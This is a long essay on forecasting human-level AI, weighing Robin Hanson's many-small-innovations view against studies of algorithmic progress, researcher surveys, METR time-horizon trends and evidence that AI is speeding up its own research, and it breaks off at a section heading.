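Whether the transformer comes close to the 10- or 100-fold improvement that would change Hanson's view depends on whether the improvement is measured in compute or in loss. The transformer's gain was equivalent to a nearly 10-fold increase in compute, but it lowered the reducible loss by only about 5%. Loss falls so slowly as compute rises that even a 5% reduction would otherwise take much more compute.

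### Taking a language model apart

Ho and colleagues couldn't measure individual innovations with statistics alone, and recommended experiments instead. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, ran such experiments to find out which innovations made up the 22,000-fold gain. They published the results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in November 2025 and revised the paper in 2026.

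They began by removing features one at a time from a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each layer's main calculation | Normalizing them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights during training | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
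| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU, an earlier function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for how fast the model learns | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these advances is a breakthrough, but the gains are uneven. Gundlach and colleagues describe years of incremental changes followed by larger transitions. They also found that papers proposing a new method reported much larger gains than later papers that tested the method alongside others. Judging AI advances by their announcements would therefore overstate how many were large.

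Together, the changes improved efficiency much less than their separate gains implied. Multiplying the separate estimates implied that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro transformer, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The Retro transformer uses the older position encoding, normalization, internal function and learning schedule. Compared with an LSTM, the modern transformer was predicted to be 21.7 times as efficient but measured only 7.9 times, so about a third of the predicted progress was missing on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine.

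The experiments left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. The innovations the researchers tested accounted for a factor of less than 10, and they estimated that those they hadn't tested accounted for less than another factor of 10. The largest untested innovation was the mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network, with an estimated gain of 2-fold or less. Multiplied together, the tested and untested innovations explained a gain of less than 100-fold.

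### Innovations that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest in scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. A gain of 7.9 at small scale could be much larger in a big training run. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and recorded how quickly the loss fell as compute increased.

In both kinds of network, the reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the modern transformer. At these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments reported in the first version of the study, this advantage rose from 6.3-fold at a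 loss of 5.3 to 26-fold at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach.

The features added to transformers after 2017 barely changed the scaling exponent, which was −0.089 for the Retro transformer. Their gains were therefore about the same at every scale tested.

The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for allocating compute. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute this saves, which gives almost no saving at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of about 1.8 at 10^21 and about 7 at 10^23. Ho and colleagues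 had earlier estimated a lower factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time.

Chinchilla is an unusual breakthrough because it corrected an earlier mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had got the scaling rule wrong in 2020, partly because they worked with small models, and the error wasted more compute as models grew. If they had got it right, much of the progress credited to Chinchilla would not have appeared in the record, although models in 2023 would have been no worse.

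The revised study extends its curves to the compute of 2023 and accounts for a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The moves from LSTMs to transformers and from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of that gain on a log scale. Everything else the researchers counted amounts to a factor of about 2.7. The first version gave about twice the total, 6,930 times, but nearly the same share, 89%. For the compute of 2025, the first version attributed a factor of 846 to the transformer and nearly 10 to Chinchilla scaling. That would make the transformer responsible for about two-thirds of the log gains, roughly three times the share Ho and colleagues gave it.

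The two studies disagree mainly because they made different assumptions. In their main model, Ho and colleagues assumed that transformers reduce loss by a fixed percentage, and they attributed most other progress to the passing of time. They also tried models in which the exponents could change. These fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't rule out that a few changes matter more and more as compute grows.

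### How far to trust the 88%

The experiments were tiny by industry standards. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and, by the usual rule of thumb, would have taken about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The first version of the study extended the curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a million times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this extrapolation matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. If the curves still had to match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that restriction, it ranged from 17 to more than two million. The transformer and Chinchilla accounted for most of the progress in every case, so their large share is better established than the size of the total gain.

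A better LSTM could also shrink the gap. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might improve how LSTMs scale. The earlier studies they cite had mixed results. One found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech processing, while another found little difference between several designs for translation, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

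Hernandez and Brown's work on translation offers a rough check on the curves at an intermediate scale. The transformer needed about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP to match Google's 2016 system, which was built on LSTMs. The curves imply that an early transformer at that scale should need about a hundredth of the LSTM system's compute, but it actually needed a ninth. The comparison is imperfect because Google's system already used attention, and translating a sentence is a different task from continuing a text. Still, it suggests either that the curves overstate the gap at larger scales, or that several years of improvements to LSTM systems had already closed much of it. In both cases, the transformer's own contribution would be smaller than the curves imply.

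The 88% is also a share of only the progress that the researchers could explain. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times their total of 3,360. If many small innovations in data, text processing and training made up the whole difference, the two big changes' share would drop to about 71%. But the 22,000 may be too high. Whitfill (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic progress could be about ten times smaller after correcting for the tendency of models with the best methods to also use the most compute.

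Finally, the result depends on using an LSTM as the baseline. The first version of the study describes a hypothetical series of modern transformers with mixtures of experts, each trained with more compute than the last but using no new inventions. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

### A smooth curve with few ideas behind it

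That example seriously weakens the case for inferring small innovations from smooth progress. Growth of 63% a year for eight years is a 50-fold gain. On a chart it would look like a series of steady improvements, even though developers had only kept buying more compute for an idea they already had. Compute has grown very regularly. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of 4.2-fold growth a year for the largest models, and suggest that this regular growth, rather than a stream of discoveries, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms.

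If they are right, Hanson's second premise is doubtful for language models, because two changes produced most of the gain in training efficiency. His conclusion about surprises holds up better. The transformer was a large innovation, but its benefits arrived gradually because nobody in 2017 was training models big enough to show most of them. Observers therefore had years of warning before its largest effects.

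The arrival date would still be predictable, but because it would depend on how fast compute grows, rather than for Hanson's reason, that luck averages out over many small steps. A slowdown in spending would hold back both hardware and measured algorithmic progress, and adding more steps would not reduce that shared effect.

The next discovery of this kind might not give as much warning. The larger model in the original transformer paper took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, while Ho and colleagues put the largest models of 2024 at around 10^25. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute as the experiments suggest, it would be more than 100 times larger at 10^25 FLOP than it was in 2017. A laboratory that found a similar improvement today would already have the computers to exploit it. It would probably test the idea on small models first, and the growth of the gain with model size would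 give some warning, but the full effect could follow within months instead of years.

### Many changes at one scale

Progress looks much more like Hanson's picture of many small innovations when compute contributes little to it. The nanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contestants have reduced the time through many separate changes to the network, the training rule and the code, each building on the last record.

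The name comes from video games, where speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as they can. Erdil and Sevilla studied those contests too, using 1,731 records in 25 categories. The typical improvement shrank almost in inverse proportion to the number of records so far, so the tenth was about 12% as large as the first. If a contest followed this pattern exactly for 50 records, the first five would supply nearly half of the total improvement on a log scale. So even when there are many records, a few early ones can account for much of the improvement. A few of the games also showed a break in the trend, where slow progress suddenly became fast, but none clearly showed two.

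The nanoGPT contest can't settle the argument with Gundlach and colleagues, because it uses only small models, and they too found only modest gains at that scale. If a change would be worth 100 times as much in a large model, the contest wouldn't show it. The contest also measures minutes rather than FLOP, so code that makes better use of the chips counts as progress even if the model needs just as many calculations. And every contestant starts with a transformer, so the contest measures improvements to an existing invention, like those Enos recorded after the first plant of an oil-cracking process had opened.

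### After the first round of training

All these estimates cover pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then adapt the model in later stages, known as post-training, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues left out post-training methods, though they noted that these can greatly improve a pre-trained model.

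The best available figure is for reasoning models, which developers train to think for longer. Gundlach and colleagues report that Ho and Berg (2025) estimated the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer, and at a halving time of eight months it equals about 27 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. However, a reasoning model uses far more compute each time it answers a question. The estimate also covers a whole shift in practice, so, as with the transformer, it is unclear whether it should count as one innovation.

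Other advances count for little when measured as compute-equivalent gains. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without making its pre-training more efficient. FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's central calculation, saves time and energy but doesn't change the number of operations. Some techniques made it possible to train one model across thousands of chips. Gundlach and colleagues compare such advances to new types of vehicle and new roads, rather than to better fuel economy.

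Reasoning models are the harder case for forecasters. A 2023 forecast based on the trend in pre-training efficiency could have predicted that trend correctly and still missed an improvement equal to two years of progress at that rate, because the trend didn't measure the source of the improvement.

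## How much distance is left, and how fast it is being covered

Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive also requires estimates of the remaining distance and the pace of progress. Hanson based his fourth premise, that much of the distance remains, on the judgement of experienced researchers, some of whom he surveyed informally from 2012 to 2017.

### How far researchers thought they had come

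Hanson's survey began at a 2012 conference for AI specialists in probability, where he presented a paper nearly twenty years after leaving the field. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the areas he knew best had covered about 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had worked in AI that long roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked researchers he met at workshops and talks how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. He asked them to use the definition of their subfield from twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can pick an area that happened to do well.

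About 15 people answered. The table shows some of the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The last column is a simple calculation that assumes each subfield keeps its average pace.

| Subfield | Year asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Human level at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
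| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | After 3993 |
| Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | Before 1993 |
| Robotics | 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
| Human-understandable explanation | 2017 | Under 0.5% | After 5997 |

Most answers were between 5% and 10%, which implies 200 to 400 years from start to finish. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that half of the subfields would take about two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates. He expected a broadly capable AI to take longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields.

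Small differences in researchers' answers can move the forecast date by centuries. Compared with an answer of 10%, an answer of 5% adds 200 years and an answer of 1% adds 1,800. There is no agreed scale for judging whether analogical reasoning has come 5% or 10% of the way.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares Hanson's results with a larger survey from 2016, in which AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how much of the distance their area had covered since they started working in it. The years remaining are calculated the same way for both. For example, if a researcher said in 2012 that their area had covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance would take 400 years. Subtracting those twenty years and the eight from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372.

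| Respondents | Median wait from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their subfield (8 people) | 142 years | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69 people) | 24 years | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, answers about narrow subfields | 44 years | 2064 |
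| 2016 survey, answers about machine learning as a whole | 32 years | 2052 |

Hanson suggested that experience explained the gap, since he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience does explain part of the gap, but the most experienced group in the 2016 survey, which had only eight members, still gave a wait less than half as long as his. Experience could make estimates more accurate, because veterans may have learned that a decade of good progress doesn't mean the goal is near. But if most of the progress came recently, a veteran's average also includes many slow years that are a poor guide to the current pace. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating. Of the nine people whose views on this Hanson recorded, four saw acceleration, three saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown.

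The answers also imply that machine learning as a whole will reach human level twelve years before its typical subfield does. That is implausible, so respondents probably weren't thinking about these percentages very carefully.

Enough time has passed for a rough check. At a steady pace, the 2013 answer for natural language processing would put that subfield about a third of the way to human level in 2026, and another researcher's 2016 answer of 10% would put it at 15%. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations, most of which depend heavily on language. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that graders now prefer a human professional's answer to that of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, less than 5% of the time. The graders are AI systems and the tasks are much tidier than whole jobs, but it is hard to believe that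 the subfield is only 15%, or even a third, of the way to human level.

### Percentages and exponential growth

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, made a more basic objection to Hanson's method. Extending past progress in a straight line assumes that the conditions behind it will continue. In the two decades before Hanson's survey, those conditions included a roughly thousandfold increase in the compute available to AI researchers. If each 5% of the distance took a thousandfold increase, the remaining distance would take many more such increases.

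Xu and Shulman calculated how much compute the largest training run could use in 2392 if two trends continued for 372 years. World output had been growing by about 3.5% a year, and the cost of a given amount of compute had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years. At those rates, a developer could spend about 10^5 times as much on a training run, and each dollar would buy about 10^48 times as much compute, for a combined increase of about 10^53. GPT-3, then the leading language model, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the largest run in 2392 would use about 10^76 FLOP.

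That is far more computation than evolution used to produce human beings, and more than ordinary irreversible computing could do with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth from the Sun. Xu and Shulman concluded that something must be wrong with the extrapolation, because such growth is physically impossible and evolution produced human intelligence with much less computation. Even the 142-year figure from the more experienced group in 2016 would imply about 10^43 FLOP, which Xu and Shulman considered less absurd but still extremely high.

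They explained the mistake with compound interest. One dollar invested at 10% a year grows to $10 billion in about 241 years. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of that amount, after 217 years. An investor who multiplied 217 by ten would expect to wait about 2,170 years, nine times the actual time. Counting tenfold increases gives a much better estimate. Growing from $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, so a tenth of the way is $10. That takes 24 years, and ten times 24 is 240, almost exactly the actual time.

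A researcher who says "10% of the way" could mean either kind of percentage. If the percentage rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in inputs, a straight-line projection is right, but it leads to 10^53 times more compute. If the percentage behaves more like dollars, most of the visible progress comes near the end, and the last 90% could take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

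Xu and Shulman preferred the second reading and supported it with an example from biology. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans, and their brains are more than a tenth the size of ours. Yet few people would say that an AI as clever as a chimpanzee was 99% or even 90% of the way to human level.

One possible reply is that a lack of ideas, rather than compute, holds AI back. Researchers with unlimited computers in 2012 might still not have known what program to run on them. In that case, the wait for human-level AI depends on how fast people find ideas, and the 10^53 would just accumulate in the meantime. The amount of compute evolution used wouldn't refute this, because researchers could have enough compute to repeat evolution without knowing how to set up the search.

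Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he has argued that better hardware drives better algorithms. He suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but that most are hard to explore on limited computers, so more of them can be shown to work as hardware improves. He has also restated his own forecast of three centuries in terms of economic growth, as about twenty doublings of the world economy at the current rate. If the economy doubled every month instead, he wrote, the same AI progress could take months.

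On that view, the survey measured an amount of growth, and the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how fast that growth happens. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues use for the largest models, a thousandfold increase in compute takes less than five years instead of twenty. So Hanson's own reasoning doesn't support counting centuries from 2012 as if inputs had kept growing at the old pace. The objection doesn't give a new date, though, because it doesn't establish how much more compute human-level AI needs.

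### Extrapolating a measured trend

Hanson's third premise is that luck averages out over many small steps. If AI improves this way, a well-measured record of its performance should follow a fairly smooth trend, which forecasters can extend. This method applies Hanson's "outside view" to test results instead of researchers' impressions, and it now gives much earlier dates for human-level AI.

The record that forecasters use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI models software tasks that people have also completed, and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task can take people before the model's success rate falls to 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December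 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Wiblin puts the horizon's doubling time at about seven months until mid-2024 and four months since then.

The table extends the trend from 12 hours in February 2026 at each of those rates, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
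| One working month | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| One working year | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 100 working years | late 2030 | 2034 |

None of these is a date for human-level AI, since the tasks are all software and the model fails half of them. But the table shows why uncertainty about distance matters less here than in Hanson's survey. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has built forecasts on METR's data, wasn't sure whether automating coding would require a horizon of one month or 100 years. Those horizons differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but on an exponential trend that moves the date by three and a half to six years.

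Kokotajlo's forecast comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which starts from METR's trend and estimates when AI could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The model allows for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. It then estimates how soon AI could match the best human researchers, and eventually top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. He moved it up to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the project reported slightly shorter timelines again the following August.

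His co-author Eli Lifland was more cautious in December 2025. He moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He also gave a 10% chance that the wait would last beyond 2085. The forecast also depends heavily on the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's settings, assuming that every doubling takes equally long delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, but if each doubling took four months, as in the recent trend, the result was 2030. He called METR's trend the best single source of evidence but said he was nervous about relying on it so much.

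Some of the trend's weaknesses would shift the date only modestly. Lee points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time of four months, that gap amounts to about 15 months. Wiblin notes that the people METR timed were new to the code they worked on, and that someone who knew it well might take as little as a tenth as long. If every horizon is ten times too long for this reason, the trend would reach any given horizon 13 months later.

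Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This doesn't explain the recent speed, however, because models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon was doubling about every six months, and on Lee's figures it has grown faster since.

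The more serious doubts are about what the tasks leave out. METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, so developers can train AI on such tasks by automatically rewarding success. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of workers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds from OpenAI and Google data that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in those companies' own work than METR's trend suggests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. A few months is a short record, but if the slower growth lasts, the dates in the table could be wrong by many years.

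METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

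Hanson's survey asked about the whole distance to human level, but he had no reliable way to measure it. METR's trend is based on much more careful measurement, but it covers only a part of that distance where AI does unusually well.

Extrapolating an exponential can also give absurd results. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast as it did in the first half of 2026, it would equal the whole world's current output in early 2028, which nobody expects. Like the 10^53-fold increase in compute, this example shows why we should ask what drives a trend before extending it.

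### More researchers and harder problems

AI has improved while the resources going into it have grown very quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. This growth has mostly kept progress steady, though it should have made progress much faster if the same effort produced the same percentage improvement every year.

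Economists have found the same pattern elsewhere. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020), whose work Cunningham and colleagues rely on, studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady growth takes an ever-increasing amount of research, because ideas get harder to find. The standard model of this is

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where L is research effort and A is the level of technology, which here means algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, constant effort would produce constant percentage growth. When β is above zero, effort has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is then equal to the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort.

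For AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. If research effort stopped growing tomorrow, the simplest version of the model, where doubling effort doubles the improvement (λ = 1), implies that efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount each year. After ten years it would be about 12 times today's level, compared with about 59,000 times if it kept tripling every year. Small improvements would continue, but each would add a smaller percentage than the last.

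The inputs can't keep growing at this rate for long. A laboratory with 3,000 staff that grew two- to threefold a year would employ between about 190,000 and 2.2 million people after six years. Wiblin expects that by 2030 the AI industry will be using a huge fraction of all the computer chips and memory made, after which it can no longer expand by taking them from other uses. Anyone who extends today's trends into the mid-2030s is therefore assuming that something will replace the growth in people and chips.

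The correction can be large. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in 2025, it found that the previous version had left out diminishing returns to software research. Fixing this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help researchers pushed the forecast for full automation of coding back by about two years. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added roughly another year.

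### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems take over more of the research from people as they improve, they could keep the trend going after hiring slows, or make it steeper. Hanson's survey couldn't have detected this effect, because it averaged over decades when people did essentially all the work.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much help it would take for progress to accelerate without any more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, and their condition has three parts:

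return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI gain from better algorithms > 1

The first is about 1, as above. The last is about 6.5, which means that algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the ECI by one point. With a return of 1, keeping up the pace takes about 15% more research effort for each point. So if each point makes research at least 15% more productive, progress can speed itself up.

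Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the engineers overestimated, which would make the true figure even lower.

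That result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a newer estimate of ten times. With the newer estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, so 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort was growing ninefold a year, the return to research would be half as high and the threshold would be about 31%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

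The laboratories' own figures are striking but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude writes 80% of the company's merged code and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. It also reported that the company's model Mythos had suggested a better research direction than its staff 64% of the time. Wiblin points out that the 64% figure covers only cases where the researchers thought they had gone wrong. Where they thought they had chosen well, AI did better only 20% of the time, and AI systems judged the results. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This spending measures how much AI labour OpenAI is buying, and only indirectly what that labour produces.

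In July 2026, Wiblin could still argue that the pace hadn't changed. Anthropic's models had jumped ahead of their trend when Mythos appeared, but then seemed to return to the old rate of improvement. He thought the company might have trained an unusually large model earlier than expected, and said another speed-up would be a big deal.

METR reported one on 5 November. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for models the public had never seen. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's wider overall range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess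 that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is changing the pace of its own development, partly because it came as a surprise. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But outsiders can't check the most important step, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes would reveal commercial secrets and could help others go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic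 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, and that the doubling applies to "well specified tasks".

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's progress had less than doubled. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration, and some comes from things that faster workers don't speed up, such as waiting for chips to run experiments. Similarly, a researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year of his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but that better tools had only kept the field's progress roughly constant over that decade.

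Even the twelvefold figure may not reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per ECI point. Spread over 16 points, it would be just over 15% per point. But the internal models are better than any public one, so ability must have risen by more than 16 points since early 2025, which lowers the per-point figure. The most recent improvement could still be above the threshold even if the average isn't. Employees had reported about half as large a gain with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, so the reported gain has since doubled. That doubling meets the threshold if the new model is no more than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5.

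How much sooner human-level AI arrives as a result depends on whether the pace of progress doubles once or keeps doubling. A single doubling cuts a 20-year wait to 10 years and a 372-year wait to 186. If the pace doubled every year, 20 years' worth of progress at today's rate would take about four years, and 372 years' worth about eight. Anthropic's data show roughly one doubling.

The size of AI advances also affects the date in a way that Hanson's argument leaves out, because it affects what type of work AI systems must do to speed up AI research. If progress consists of many modest improvements, AI systems can speed it up without great ideas, as long as they can find many small ones using few resources for each. Thousands of competent but unoriginal assistants would help much less if progress depended on rare breakthroughs. Someone who accepts Hanson's first two premises therefore has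 more reason to expect AI to accelerate AI research than someone who thinks progress depends on breakthroughs.

The nanoGPT speedrun is a natural test of this. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR set six AI models to work on the contest. People had already cut the training time 33-fold through 82 improvements, averaging about 4% each. Each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and most of that time went on ideas that failed. With up to $10,000 per run, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The other four did worse, and two of them made no real progress.

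The AI models started from code that people had already optimised heavily, so the easy gains were gone. AI may find plenty of easy gains elsewhere, but those could run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The robot speeds up the harvest for a while, but people still have to pick the apples it can't reach.

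The hardest tasks for current systems seem to be those that call for judgement over long periods. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI manager has run since spring 2026. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it sometimes forgot to order food and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. After two months, $16,000 of the original $18,000 was gone. Many cafés with human managers fail too, and Wiblin thinks AI is getting better at such work, but he couldn't find any measure of whether its ability there is catching up with its ability at coding or falling further behind.

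## Whether human-level AI waits on a missing ingredient

Forecasts that extend METR's trend assume that more progress of the current kind leads to human-level AI. If human-level AI also needs a discovery that nobody has made, the trend could continue for decades without human-level AI arriving, or one team could build it well before the forecast date. Hanson's second premise, that AI follows the usual pattern of innovation, implies that no such discovery is needed. The record of past discoveries can't establish this, so the premise also depends on Hanson's view of what intelligence is.

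### The case for many tools

Hanson set out this view in *Irreducible Detail*, a 2014 blog post. He began with subjects where general theories help only up to a point. For example, no single method breaks every code, so code breakers must learn many specific weaknesses. He thought intelligence was similar, because each task a mind performs draws on many of its specialised tools. In his account, having more and better tools matters much more than how they fit together. He concluded that there may be "no powerful general theories to be discovered" that would revolutionise AI.

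A reader noticed that some of Hanson's examples are hard to capture in a general theory because the system adapts to the theory. A formula that predicted share prices would stop working once traders used it. Most problems that minds solve don't adapt in this way, so finance and code breaking are weak evidence about intelligence. Hanson's example of ecosystems, whose details depend on many other details, is a closer comparison.

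In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson compared the brain to a 100,000-line program that spends 90% of its running time on 100 of those lines. A brain runs all its parts at once, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. Someone who understood that 90% would still lack 99.9% of the code, including the parts that handle rare situations.

He also pointed out that computers passed the computing power of a cockroach's brain long ago, yet no machine could do everything a cockroach does. He said an artificial insect able to survive among simulated predators and parasites would impress him more than a device that performed a bee's dance. The cockroach example shows that hardware isn't enough, but not whether machines lack thousands of small tricks or one undiscovered way to learn them.

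The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby reached a similar conclusion from studying natural minds. In an essay for the website Edge (2023), he proposed an "iron law of intelligence", under which a program that improves performance on one kind of problem worsens performance on others. He thought this law ruled out a master algorithm, and that intelligence grows by adding different programs together.

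Large language models are hard to reconcile with a strict version of this view. One learning procedure produces a single network that can translate, write software and answer legal questions. The network may contain thousands of specialised tools, but training built them, so nobody had to invent a separate one for each task. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* proposes something similar for people, whereas evolutionary psychologists picture the mind as a "crowded zoo" of evolved programs. Even if Hanson is right about how many tools a mind contains, he could be wrong about how many of them people have to invent, which is what the arrival date depends on.

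### The case for a simple core

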